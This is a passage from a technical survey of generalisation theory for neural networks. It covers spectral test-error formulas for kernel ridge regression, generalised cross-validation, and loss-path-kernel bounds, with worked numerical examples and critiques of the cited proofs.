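where ‖f‖ is the RKHS norm and the number ρ ≥ 0 is called the ridge. The solution is f(x) = k(x)·(H + ρI)⁻¹y. With ρ = 0, this is the function that a very wide network computes after training to convergence from zero output. A positive ridge acts much like early stopping. It leaves a fraction ρ/(λᵢ + ρ) of the labels unfitted along the eigenvector vᵢ, while training for a time t leaves e^(−λᵢt), and the two roughly agree when ρ = 1/t. "Test error" here means the expected squared error on a fresh example, including the noise in its label.

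### The spectral formula

Let μᵢ and φᵢ again be the population eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, which describe the kernel for an unlimited sample. Let bᵢ be the coefficient of the true function along φᵢ, and σ² the variance of the label noise. The formula first requires solving

n = Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + c) + ρ/c

for c. The right-hand side falls as c grows, so there is exactly one positive solution. The fraction sᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + c) is the share of the true function's component along φᵢ that the model learns on average. It is close to 1 when μᵢ is much larger than c and close to 0 when μᵢ is much smaller. Then

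bias = Σᵢ (1 − sᵢ)² bᵢ² + σ²,

test error = bias × n/(n − Σᵢ sᵢ²),

and the variance is the difference between the two. The bias consists of the signal the model misses and the unavoidable noise. The factor n/(n − Σᵢ sᵢ²) is always above 1 and measures how much the model overfits. For eigenvalues that fall as i^(−a), it tends to a as n grows with ρ = 0, which is where the limit aσ² for tempered overfitting comes from.

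Bordelon and colleagues derived the formula for noise-free labels in two ways. In the first, they tracked how the average solution changes when one training example is added. This change is a ratio of two random quantities, and they approximated its average by the ratio of the averages. In the second, they used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered materials.

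*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) derives the formula more simply, starting from an exact result. When ρ = 0, the map from the true function to the learned one is a projection onto the n-dimensional space spanned by the functions K(x, xᵢ), and the trace of such a projection is n. The learned shares of any complete set of orthogonal functions therefore add up to exactly n, whatever the kernel and the sample. With a positive ridge they add up to less. A kernel can thus learn some functions well only by learning others badly. To derive the formula from this result, Simon and colleagues had to assume that the kernel's features behave like independent Gaussian variables.

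The fixed total also limits what a tangent kernel can learn. The parity of d bits is +1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. For odd d, Simon and colleagues showed that any kernel that depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them has a test error of at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))² on parity with n training examples. The tangent kernel of a fully connected network is such a kernel. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1, and reducing the error to 0.5 for 31 bits takes at least 314 million examples.

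### The 1,000-point example again

The earlier example had 1,000 points and a kernel matrix with one eigenvalue of 300 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.2. A population with one eigenvalue of 0.3 and a huge number of tiny ones that add up to 0.2 produces almost exactly this matrix. Suppose the true function lies along the top eigenfunction, with b₁² = 0.95, and the noise variance is 0.05. With ρ = 0, the equation gives c = 0.0002. The model then learns more than 99.9% of the top component, the overfitting factor is 1.001, and the predicted test error is 0.050.

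On the same data, the main term of Arora and colleagues' bound on the absolute error was 0.71. A squared error of 0.050 means an average absolute error of at most 0.22. For random labels, the formula predicts a test error of 1.00, the same as always predicting zero, and the main term of the bound was 3.2.

The formula also predicts that training on a few examples can give a higher test error than training on none. If the target lies entirely along the tiny eigenvalues, two training examples give c = 0.15 and a test error of 1.29, because the model wrongly fits the target with the top eigenfunction. Simon and colleagues proved from the formula that this happens whenever the target is an eigenfunction with an eigenvalue below Σⱼμⱼ² / (2(Σⱼμⱼ + ρ)), which is 0.09 here.

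### From training error to test error

The formula has a consequence that connects the training residuals directly to the test error:

training error = (ρ/(nc))² × test error,

where the training error is the mean squared residual. The factor does not depend on the true function or the noise. It depends only on the spectrum, the ridge and the sample size, so anyone who knows the spectrum can convert training error into test error. The table shows this for the 1,000-point example.

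| Ridge ρ | Training error | Factor (ρ/(nc))² | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.69 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.96 | 0.051 |
| 100 | 0.109 | 0.99 | 0.110 |

The training error alone predicts the test error poorly, since it rises from 0 to 0.049 while the test error barely changes. With a large ridge, the factor is close to 1 and the two errors are nearly equal. In that case, c is close to ρ/n for any spectrum.

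Simon and colleagues used this to explain why, as Nakkiran and colleagues observed, a network's test error early in training barely depends on the size of its training set. If the loss is an average over examples, a given training time corresponds to a fixed value of ρ/n. As long as c stays close to ρ/n, more data does not change c, and the test error stays the same. The sample size starts to matter only when the network comes close to fitting its training set. In their experiments, kernel regression on MNIST reproduced the pattern seen in a residual network trained on CIFAR-10.

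### Leave-one-out residuals

The spectral formula requires the population eigenvalues and the true function, which are unknown in practice. An older statistical method estimates test error from the sample alone by removing one example, training on the rest, and measuring the error on the removed example. Doing this for each of the n examples normally takes n training runs, but ridge regression needs only one.

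1. Train on every example except i, and let p be the prediction at xᵢ.
2. Put example i back with the label p instead of yᵢ. The model already fits this label exactly, so the new term in the objective is zero and the solution stays the same.
3. The fitted values are Sy, with S = H(H + ρI)⁻¹, so they are linear in the labels. Changing the label from p to yᵢ raises the fitted value at xᵢ by Sᵢᵢ(yᵢ − p). The number Sᵢᵢ is the leverage of example i, the influence of its label on its own prediction.
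4. The residual of the full model is therefore rᵢ = (1 − Sᵢᵢ)(yᵢ − p).

The error on the omitted example is thus rᵢ/(1 − Sᵢᵢ). Write A = (H + ρI)⁻¹. Since r = ρAy and 1 − Sᵢᵢ = ρAᵢᵢ, the ridge cancels, and the leave-one-out residual is [Ay]ᵢ/Aᵢᵢ. For a model that fits its training data exactly, it becomes

[H⁻¹y]ᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

The numerator is the residual on training example i accumulated over training, the same quantity that determines how far the weights move. Even when the final residuals are all zero, the accumulated ones still contain information about test error.

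The leave-one-out formula can be checked on the earlier pair of inputs, 60 degrees apart. The kernel matrix H has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 off it, so H⁻¹ has 9/4 on the diagonal and −3/4 off it. If both labels are 1, both entries of H⁻¹y are 3/2, and the leave-one-out residuals are (3/2)/(9/4) = 2/3. If the labels are 1 and −1, the residuals are 3/(9/4) = 4/3 in size. Training on one point and testing on the other gives the same errors. A model fitted to a single label of 1 predicts (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3 at the other point, so its error there is 2/3 if the true label is 1 and 4/3 if it is −1.

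### Generalised cross-validation

Craven and Wahba proposed a simplification in 1978, called generalised cross-validation (GCV). It replaces the leverage of each example by the average leverage:

GCV = mean squared training residual / (1 − average leverage)² = n · y·(H + ρI)⁻²y / (Tr (H + ρI)⁻¹)².

As the ridge goes to zero, the residuals vanish and the average leverage goes to 1, so the middle expression becomes 0/0, as Shinkyu (2026) notes in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*. The right-hand expression still has a limit, because a factor ρ² cancels from the squared residuals and the squared denominator. The limit is n·y·H⁻²y / (Tr H⁻¹)². In the 1,000-point example, it equals 1,000 × 1,250/4,995² = 0.050, which agrees with the spectral formula.

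This agreement arises because Tr (H + ρI)⁻¹ is close to 1/c in a large sample. One minus the average leverage is ρ/n times this trace, so it is close to ρ/(nc), the square root of the factor that converts test error into training error. GCV is therefore the spectral formula with c estimated from the training inputs.

Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, derived the same expression from random matrix theory. They write the ridge as λ = ρ/n, and with this substitution their estimator is identical to GCV. They called c the signal capture threshold, because the model captures the components of the true function whose eigenvalues lie well above it.

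They tested the estimator with several standard kernels on telling sevens from nines in MNIST, with 2,000 training images, and on separating two classes of events in the Higgs particle-physics data, with 1,000. The estimate closely followed the test error over a wide range of ridges and kernel widths. On 200 MNIST images, both GCV and fourfold cross-validation selected the kernel width and ridge with the lowest error, while a common alternative, the likelihood of the labels under a Gaussian model, selected ridges that were too large.

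The measure y·H⁻¹y of Arora and colleagues divides each squared label component by its eigenvalue, while GCV divides it by the squared eigenvalue and then by the square of the average of 1/λᵢ. Small eigenvalues raise both the numerator and the denominator of GCV, so they do not by themselves increase the estimate. Multiplying every 1/λᵢ by the same constant leaves GCV unchanged.

### Tests on finite networks

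Bordelon and colleagues compared their formula with trained networks as well as kernels. For one network, with a single hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons and 30-dimensional inputs on a sphere, the measured test errors closely matched the theory. On a sphere in d dimensions, about d^k/k! independent polynomials of degree k share one eigenvalue, and the error on that degree starts to fall once the number of training examples reaches about d^k/k!. In 30 dimensions, linear functions therefore need a few dozen examples and quadratic ones several hundred.

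The formula also matched the test error of kernel regression and a trained network on 8,000 MNIST images. Bordelon and colleagues computed the spectrum and the target coefficients from all 8,000 images, including those outside the training subsets, so this checked the formula but did not forecast test error from training data alone. Simon and colleagues found good agreement for networks with four hidden layers on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in one experiment it held down to a width of 20.

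In the largest test, the predictions used only training data. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, computed empirical tangent kernels of residual networks with 18 to 101 layers. One network had random weights, and the others had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and given a new random output layer. They then ran kernel regression on five image data sets with many sample sizes and ridges. These kernels perform much better than the infinite-width ones. On CIFAR-10, the kernel of a pretrained network misclassified 6.7% of test images, compared with 4.3% for the same network after further training on CIFAR-10.

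They compared three estimates of the test error:

- GCV.
- A norm-based estimate, the RKHS norm of the learned function divided by √n. With ρ = 0, it is √(y·H⁻¹y/n), the main term of Arora and colleagues without the factor √2.
- A spectrum-only estimate, which treats the true function as spread at random over the features. It has two free parameters, for signal and noise, and Wei and colleagues fitted them to the measured test errors, which gave this estimate an advantage.

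The table shows the correlation of each estimate with the measured test error. The last three columns give the exponent at which the error, or its estimate, scales with sample size when the ridge is tuned. A negative exponent means that the error falls as the sample size grows.

| Data and network | GCV | Spectrum-only | Norm-based | Measured exponent | GCV exponent | Norm exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
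| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18, random | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 | −0.166 | −0.192 | +0.121 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 | −0.162 | −0.182 | +0.044 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, pretrained | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 | −0.124 | −0.124 | +0.166 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 | – | – | – |
| Food-101, ResNet-101, pretrained | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 | −0.099 | −0.085 | +0.188 |

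More than 90% of the GCV predictions were within 0.09 of the measured error, in both absolute and relative terms. The small misses came mostly at small ridges. The norm-based estimate had the wrong sign throughout, predicting more error with more data. The growing norms that Nagarajan and Kolter found in trained networks thus also appear in plain kernel regression, where the kernel is fixed.

Wei and colleagues also investigated why pretraining helps. On CIFAR-100, the eigenvalues of the pretrained kernel fall more slowly than those of the random one, so by eigenvalues alone it should generalise worse. But the labels lie much more along its leading eigenfunctions. With a tuned ridge, test error fell as n^(−0.124) for the pretrained kernel and n^(−0.014) for the random one, so sixteen times as much data reduces the error by 29% and 4% respectively.

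### Predicting the spectrum from the data

Wei and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of H/n converge to the population eigenvalues too slowly to replace them in the spectral formula. In the 1,000-point example, 999 eigenvalues of H/n equal 0.0002, but the corresponding population eigenvalues are all practically zero.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, found another way to obtain the spectrum. For kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, they proposed that the eigenfunctions are close to Hermite polynomials, a standard family suited to Gaussian data. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is a coefficient set by the kernel and the polynomial's degree, times the variances of the data along the directions it involves. A squared direction counts twice. If two directions have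 variances 0.5 and 0.1, the quadratic polynomial in the first direction gets a factor of 0.25 and the product of the two directions a factor of 0.05, so the model learns the former from fewer examples.

They proved this for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and otherwise treat it as a hypothesis. It held well on several image data sets. They used the covariance matrix of the images and a polynomial decomposition of the labels to predict how the test error of kernel regression falls with sample size on CIFAR-5m, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet, without building a kernel matrix.

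### Proofs from 2020 to 2026

Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues proved bounds on the error of their approximations in 2020, assuming Gaussian features. The bounds are useful only if the ridge ρ is well above √n times the average value of K(x, x). For the tangent kernel with 10,000 examples, the ridge must be well above 50, which is far from the setting of a network trained to convergence. Wei and colleagues replaced the Gaussian assumption with a weaker one, that the kernel matrix follows a local form of the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of large random matrices. Their bound on the error of GCV also needs a ridge above order √n, and they left open the natural case of a ridge that does not grow with n.

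Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, closed part of this gap by proving that GCV is accurate for all ridges from zero up to a maximum at once, for finite samples and nonlinear kernels. The proof requires that the leading eigenfunctions do not take extreme values too often, and that the remaining ones together add almost a multiple of the identity to the kernel matrix, as the tiny eigenvalues in the 1,000-point example do. That multiple acts like a ridge even when ρ = 0.

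For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, and any kernel that depends only on their inner product, the spectral formula has a relative error of order

√(d^(ℓ−1)/n) + √(n/d^(ℓ+1)),

up to logarithms, where ℓ is the integer nearest to log n/log d. For d = 24 and n = 20,000, this is 0.42 before constants and logarithms. In their simulations at d = 24, the formula fitted far better than that, for every sample size from 2 to 20,000. It also fitted the tangent kernel of a ReLU network of depth 5 on MNIST with ρ = 0. For general kernels, the error limit contains the inverse sixth power of the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. With a fixed kernel and input distribution, that sum shrinks as n grows, so the guarantee at ρ = 0 weakens.

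Two results from 2026 concern linear regression. Shinkyu proved that GCV converges to the test error, even for zero and some negative ridges, when the true function deviates from a linear one, as long as the mean squared deviation goes to zero. In simulations with 100 examples and up to 4,000 features, choosing the ridge by GCV did about as well as choosing the best ridge with hindsight. The theorem needs the number of features to grow in proportion to n and the eigenvalues of their covariance to stay within fixed limits. Tangent kernels violate the second condition because their eigenvalues tend to zero. *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices* (2026) proves that GCV is within order 1/√n of the test error for ridges λ = ρ/n in a fixed positive range.

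### Why the estimates are not guarantees

All these proofs assume conditions on the data distribution that nobody can check from a sample. Misiakiewicz and Saeed note that one can easily construct kernels whose test error does not settle around a predictable value at any sample size. The Gaussian assumption can also give the wrong test error, as it did for tempered overfitting in one dimension.

GCV is inaccurate when examples differ greatly in leverage. For example, three inputs might all have label 1, with two of them 10 degrees apart and the third perpendicular to both. The leave-one-out residuals are 0.07 for each of the close pair and 1 for the isolated input, so their mean square is 0.34. GCV gives 0.018 because it averages the trace in its denominator over all three inputs. The close pair dominates that trace, so GCV underestimates the error on the isolated input.

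Leave-one-out residuals need no such averaging. The omitted example is a fresh draw for a model trained on the other n − 1, so the mean squared leave-one-out residual equals, on average over samples, the test error of a model trained on n − 1 examples. This holds for every distribution, provided the examples are independent, but the estimate from a single sample can be far from the test error. Suppose one input in 100,000 has the label 1,000 and all others have the label 0. A model that predicts 0 everywhere has a test error of 10, but 99% of samples of 1,000 examples contain no input labelled 1,000, and on those samples both GCV and the leave-one-out estimate are zero. A bound would have to exclude this case through an explicit assumption, such as the limit of 1 on the labels in the theorem of Arora and colleagues.

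Independence matters in ordinary data too. If a training set contains several photographs of each object, removing one photograph leaves near-copies of it behind. The estimate of test error is then too low for new objects.

Both estimates also depend on the squared loss, because the derivation uses fitted values that are linear in the labels. Wei and colleagues list classification accuracy under the logistic loss as a possible extension.

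The kernel must also be fixed before training. The experiments of Wei and colleagues met this condition because the networks had learned their features from ImageNet, not from the data sets being tested. If a network learns its kernel from the same n examples, removing one example also changes the kernel, so the formula for the leave-one-out residual no longer holds.

Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, used the estimator as a training objective. They adjusted all the weights of a network by gradient descent to minimise the GCV value of its tangent kernel, then predicted with kernel regression. On synthetic data with 1,000 examples, and on MNIST and Higgs, this gave a lower test error than both the same network trained in the usual way and kernel regression with that trained network's tangent kernel. They had to measure these errors on separate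 data because Misiakiewicz and Saeed's proof covers only the choice of the ridge, a single number, for one kernel. Schwab and colleagues chose among as many kernels as the network has weight settings, and the lowest GCV value in so large a set can be low by chance.

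## 2020 to 2026: bounds that follow the kernel as it changes during training

The bounds for wide networks and estimates such as GCV assume a kernel that does not depend on the training labels. In networks of ordinary size, the kernel changes during training in response to those labels. Measurements from 2020 and 2022 show that much of these networks' accuracy comes from this change. Later bounds replace the fixed kernel with one accumulated over the whole training run.

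### How much the kernel changes

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs and compared its kernel matrices at different times, ignoring overall scale. The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs, then kept changing at a slower, steady rate. The pattern was the same with a constant learning rate, so the usual late cuts in the learning rate do not explain the slowdown.

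To see how much changes in the kernel matter, Fort and colleagues trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linearisation at that point, and continued training the linear model. Linearising at the start gives the ordinary tangent-kernel method. Linearising after three or four epochs cut the test error to a third or less of that method's, and a linear model started between epochs 30 and 90 matched the fully trained network. Nonlinear training continued at a very low learning rate still beat the linear model if the switch came within the first few epochs, so a large learning rate is not the only cause of the difference.

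Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how quickly test error falls as the training set grows when models learn to tell dogs from horses in realistic synthetic images. They compared a convolutional network with its own tangent kernels, and chose the scaling and the optimiser so that all the models would coincide at infinite width. Test error fell as a power of the sample size n. The last column of the table converts each exponent into the extra data needed to halve the error.

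| Model | Exponent of n | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | −0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | −0.213 | 26 times |
| Empirical kernel at initialisation | −0.185 | 42 times |
| Empirical kernel after training on 16,000 images | −0.103 | about 840 times |
| Empirical kernel after training on 64,000 images | −0.097 | about 1,300 times |

Trained kernels can predict well despite the low exponents in the last two rows. When Vyas and colleagues fitted kernels to only 500 examples, the error kept falling as they trained the kernels on more images, up to about a million. A kernel fitted to the same examples that had trained it also came very close to the network's accuracy. But a kernel frozen after 16,000 images gains little from further examples, whereas the network's kernel keeps improving as the sample grows. No fixed kernel in the experiment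 matched the rate at which the network's error fell with sample size.

The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed the width, the learning rate or the optimiser, with exponents between −0.262 and −0.333. At a fixed sample of 4,000 images, widening the network first lowered its error and then raised it towards the infinite-width kernel's error. The extreme width that the theorems require can therefore make a network worse, though Vyas and colleagues do not claim that this happens for every data set or architecture.

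They disagreed with Fort and colleagues about timing. On logarithmic scales, the error of the extracted kernel stayed almost flat for the first 140 batches, about half an epoch, then fell at a constant rate until the network's training error was below 5%, at epoch 32. They considered the two sets of measurements compatible, because a steady fall on logarithmic scales looks like an early drop followed by a slowdown on linear scales. In both accounts the kernel keeps improving long after the first few epochs.

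### Targets that depend on one direction

Single-index models offer one theoretical explanation for why learned features need less data. In these models, the label depends on the input only through its projection onto one unknown direction, y = g(β·x) + noise, where x is a Gaussian vector in d dimensions and β has length 1. The tangent kernel of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, so learning a polynomial of degree p with it takes on the order of d^p examples. A network can turn its first-layer weights towards β, which leaves only the one-variable function g to learn.

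According to Chen, Wang and colleagues, earlier work found that d^s or d^(s/2) examples are sufficient for networks, depending on the algorithm. The information exponent s is the degree of the lowest non-constant term when g is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, and it is never larger than p. If d = 100 and g is a polynomial of degree 5 with a linear term, then s = 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a kernel method then needs about 10¹⁰ examples, while d^s is 100.

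### A prediction as a sum over training examples

The residual equation is exact at every width, and so is a formula for the network's predictions. Suppose that gradient flow minimises the average loss over n examples. Let ℓ′ᵢ(t) be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output, and K_t the empirical tangent kernel at time t. Example i then changes the output on a new input x at the rate −ℓ′ᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ)/n. Adding this up over time gives

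f(x; T) = f(x; 0) − (1/n) Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt.

The trained network's output at an input x is its initial output plus one contribution from each training example. An example contributes more if its gradient was similar to the gradient at x while the loss on that example was still changing the weights. If the kernel is constant, it comes out of the integral over training time, and each example's coefficient is its accumulated residual, which determines how far the weights move.

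Pedro Domingos gave a formula of this kind in 2020 for every model trained by gradient descent. He used the path kernel, the integral of K_t(x, xᵢ) over the training run, and weighted each example by an average of its loss derivative along the path. The result looks like a kernel method, but its weights depend on x. In an ordinary kernel method the weights are constants, and the RKHS norm bounds rely on that. Chen, Huang and colleagues point out in *Analyzing Generalization of Neural Networks through Loss Path Kernels* (2023) that this makes Domingos's model potentially much more complex than a typical kernel method. Moving the loss derivative into the kernel makes the weights constant, but the kernel is then generally not symmetric, and so not a valid kernel.

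### The loss path kernel

Chen, Huang and colleagues solved both problems by following the loss instead of the output. Write z for an example (x, y) and θ_t for the weights at time t. The loss path kernel is

K_T(z, z′) = ∫₀ᵀ ⟨∇ℓ(θ_t, z), ∇ℓ(θ_t, z′)⟩ dt,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on one example with respect to the weights. It is symmetric, and the loss on any example after training is

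ℓ(θ_T, z) = ℓ(θ₀, z) − (1/n) Σᵢ K_T(z, zᵢ).

Every training example has the same weight, −1/n. The formula holds for any continuously differentiable network, however narrow.

The kernel depends on the training sample, so the bound for a fixed kernel does not apply directly. As their class, Chen, Huang and colleagues took the losses that training could produce from every possible sample, provided their RKHS norm is at most B. Their bound on the Rademacher complexity is

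R ≤ (B/n) √( sup Σᵢ K(zᵢ, zᵢ) + Σ_{i≠j} Δᵢⱼ ),

where the supremum is over all the kernels in the class. The number Δᵢⱼ is half the difference between the largest and the smallest value that these kernels give to the pair (zᵢ, zⱼ). For a fixed kernel the off-diagonal terms average to zero. With many kernels, the supremum can choose a kernel after the signs are drawn, taking the largest value when the product of two signs is +1 and the smallest when it is −1. The average of these two choices is Δᵢⱼ.

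Chen, Wang and colleagues later listed serious defects in this bound. It contains a supremum over infinitely many kernels, which cannot be computed. It has about n² off-diagonal terms, so it does not shrink as n grows unless the Δᵢⱼ do. Evaluating it also requires training on samples other than the given one.

Chen, Huang and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on 1,000 MNIST images to tell ones from sevens. They estimated the suprema by training on up to 100 other random samples. The estimated bound was 0.03, compared with 1.44 for Cao and Gu's bound and 140.7 for a 2017 norm-based bound. The figure of 0.03 is the smaller of the estimates from this bound and a second form of it. It is not a guarantee, because a maximum over 100 samples can only underestimate the supremum over all of them. The full class can include a sample that contains only images of ones, and a network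 trained on it would misclassify every seven. Chen, Huang and colleagues used extreme value theory to extrapolate to the full supremum and found little difference, but extrapolation from typical samples cannot reveal such rare samples.

They also dropped the suprema and added the resulting score to the training loss to rank 100 network architectures after one or two epochs. On CIFAR-100, the architectures selected this way after two epochs reached an average accuracy of 72.8%, compared with 73.5% for the best architecture in the search space. There was no proof for the simplified score at the time.

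### A bound from a single training run

In 2025, Chen, Wang and colleagues used algorithmic stability to remove the suprema. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is L-Lipschitz and β-smooth in the weights.

1. *Stable weights.* When two runs start from the same weights and differ in one training example, the distance between them grows at a rate of at most 2L/n plus β times the distance itself, so after time t it is at most (2L/(βn))(e^(βt) − 1).
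2. *Similar kernels.* Nearby weights give similar gradients, so replacing one example changes any value of the loss path kernel by at most order e^(βT)/n. For most samples, the value is therefore within order e^(βT)/√n of its mean.
3. *A smaller class.* The class therefore needs to contain only the kernels of typical samples. The sum of the diagonal values K(zᵢ, zᵢ) under any of these kernels differs from its value in the actual run by at most order e^(βT)√n. The sum itself can be of order n, so the difference is relatively small when training is short.
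4. *The norm.* The squared RKHS norm is the average of K_T over all pairs of training examples. This equals the squared gradient of the training loss integrated over time, which under gradient flow is exactly the fall in the training loss. The norm is thus at most 1.
5. *The main term.* The usual kernel bound multiplies the norm by the square root of the diagonal sum, and the uniform convergence theorem doubles the result.

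The main term is

Γ = (2/n) · √( L_S(θ₀) − L_S(θ_T) ) · √( Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇ℓ(θ_t, zᵢ)‖² dt ),

where L_S is the training loss. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the full bound is

generalisation gap ≤ Γ + ε + 3√( log(4n/δ) / 2n ).

For a non-convex loss, the side term ε is the smaller of e^(T/2)/n^(3/4) and √(T/n), up to constants and logarithms. One can compute Γ from a single training run by recording the gradient of each example's loss. For stochastic gradient descent, the corresponding Γ is a sum over batches and is exactly twice the simplified score that Chen, Huang and colleagues had used to rank architectures.

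Chen, Wang and colleagues also proved that the kernel estimate is the best possible for the class they analyse, up to a constant factor. That class is larger than necessary because it allows the weight vector in feature space to point in any direction, whereas training produces only one for each sample. They suggest that a smaller class could tighten the bound.

### The bound in the kernel regime

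For the squared loss ½(y − f)², Chen, Wang and colleagues bound Γ by the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix:

Γ ≤ √( (2 λ_max/λ_min) · (‖r(0)‖²/n) · (1 − e^(−2λ_min T/n)) ).

Here λ_max and λ_min are upper and lower limits on the kernel's eigenvalues throughout training, and r(0) is the initial residual. With labels of ±1 and zero initial output, ‖r(0)‖²/n is 1, so the bound at convergence is √(2λ_max/λ_min). This is at least √2 and usually grows with n, since λ_max grows in proportion to n. For the earlier 1,000-point kernel matrix, with eigenvalues of 300 and 0.2, the bound is about 55.

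Much of this looseness comes from the eigenvalue estimate. The proof replaces every diagonal value K(xᵢ, xᵢ) by λ_max, but for the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel the diagonal values are all 1/2. With this value and a constant kernel, the integrals in Γ have closed forms, and at convergence

Γ = √( y·H⁻¹y / (2n) ).

This is half the main term of Arora and colleagues, but for a different loss. Chen, Wang and colleagues obtained the same expression as an upper bound in their result for kernel regression. It shrinks as 1/√n when y·H⁻¹y stays bounded, as it does for noise-free linear and quadratic targets. With noisy labels, y·H⁻¹y grows at least in proportion to n, so Γ does not go to zero.

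Chen, Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage that the norm in their bound never exceeds 1, while the norm under a fixed kernel can grow with the sample size. In the closed form, this growth appears instead in the diagonal sum, which contains y·H⁻¹y. The norm is bounded because it measures only the fall in the training loss, but the gradients of examples that take long to fit keep adding to the sum.

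In the 1,000-point example with structured labels, Γ is 0.36 at convergence. The spectral formula predicted a squared test error of 0.050, which is a loss of 0.025 here. Always predicting zero gives a loss of 0.5. Stopping at time 0.1, as in the earlier example, lowers Γ to 0.08 and leaves a training loss of 0.02.

The side term is a bigger problem at convergence. Because this bound uses the average loss, the slowest component of the residual decays at rate λ_min/n, where λ_min is at most 1/2. Fitting that component takes a training time T several times larger than n, so the cap √(T/n) exceeds 1 even before its constants are included. The full bound is then vacuous for any value of Γ.

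### The bound for a learned direction

Chen, Wang and colleagues also evaluated Γ for a network that learns a single-index target. They used a training procedure by Bietti and colleagues, in which all neurons share one direction and a penalty of strength λ limits the output weights. Up to logarithms,

Γ ≤ √( d^(s/2+1)/(nλ²) + λ²d ).

This goes to zero if λ shrinks faster than 1/√d and the sample size is at least of order d^(s/2+2). With d = 100 and s = 1, that is about 10⁵ examples, far fewer than the 10¹⁰ that a kernel method needs for a target of degree 5.

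A network that ignores its inputs also has a small gap, so a small gap does not show that the network has learned the target. The theorem of Bietti and colleagues, which guarantees that the network finds the right direction, requires at least d^s/λ⁴ examples. With λ below 1/√d, that is more than d^(s+2), or 10⁶ in the example. The combined guarantee still needs far less data than a kernel when p is well above s + 2, but not when p is close to s. The general theorem also does not strictly cover this case, because the squared loss with Gaussian noise is unbounded.

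### How closely Γ follows the measured gap

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested Γ in three experiments:

- *A small network.* They trained a network with 400 hidden softplus neurons to separate cats from dogs in 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the logistic loss and 8,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent. Γ rose and then levelled off, as the measured gap did.
- *ResNet-18.* They trained this residual network on all of CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs with stochastic gradient descent. The network first learned useful features and then overfitted, and Γ correlated well with the gap throughout. A larger residual network gave similar results.
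- *Label noise.* They repeated the cat and dog experiment with a share of the labels replaced by random ones. Both Γ and the gap increased with that share.

For the small network, the norm-based bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky was 12,557 after training. Γ was far smaller, but this is a very weak comparison because any bound above 1 is vacuous here.

Part of the correlation over time follows from the definition of Γ. Under gradient flow the training loss never rises and the accumulated squared gradients can only grow, so Γ can never fall. The gap also usually widens as a network fits its training set. Two quantities that both rise and then level off will correlate even if one does not explain the other. The label-noise test is more informative, but there too the gap has to grow with the share of random labels, as in the similar test by Arora and colleagues.

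Chen, Wang and colleagues propose monitoring Γ to decide when to stop training without test data. Because Γ only grows, its value alone cannot show when to stop. The sum of Γ and the training loss can have a minimum, as it does in the 1,000-point example, but stopping there is sound only if the terms omitted from the plots do not matter.

### The terms outside the plots

The small network trained for 8,000 steps of size 0.01, so its training time was T = 80. For 4,000 examples and with all constants set to 1, the exponential form of the side term, e^(T/2)/n^(3/4), is smaller than the cap √(T/n) only up to about T = 6. At T = 80 the exponential form is about 5 × 10¹⁴, so the cap applies. The cap is 0.14 times L times a constant, where L is the largest gradient norm that any example's loss can have. The confidence term adds 0.13 for δ = 0.01. These additions depend on the training time and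 sample size, so they would be the same for true and random labels.

For ResNet-18 the added terms are far larger. The proof for stochastic gradient descent covers a grid of possible norms for every batch at once, which gives a confidence term of 3√((N log n + log(2/δ))/2n) for N batches. With n = 50,000 images, fifty epochs in batches of 128 make about 19,500 batches, so this term alone is 4.4. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the gap of such a network, although the plotted Γ can follow it.

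The experiments also fall outside the assumptions. The logistic loss is unbounded, although one could cap it. ResNet-18 uses ReLU neurons, whose gradients are discontinuous, so no finite β exists for it. The theorems describe training with infinitely small steps, and Chen, Wang and colleagues leave large learning rates to future work.

The preprint's proof has two gaps, both in the step that controls the off-diagonal terms of the kernel matrix. The last line of that step drops a factor of about √n. With that factor restored, the side term is of order √(T log n/n) even for short training. This is no smaller than the worst-case size of Γ, 2L√(T/n), so the claim that Γ dominates for short runs does not follow.

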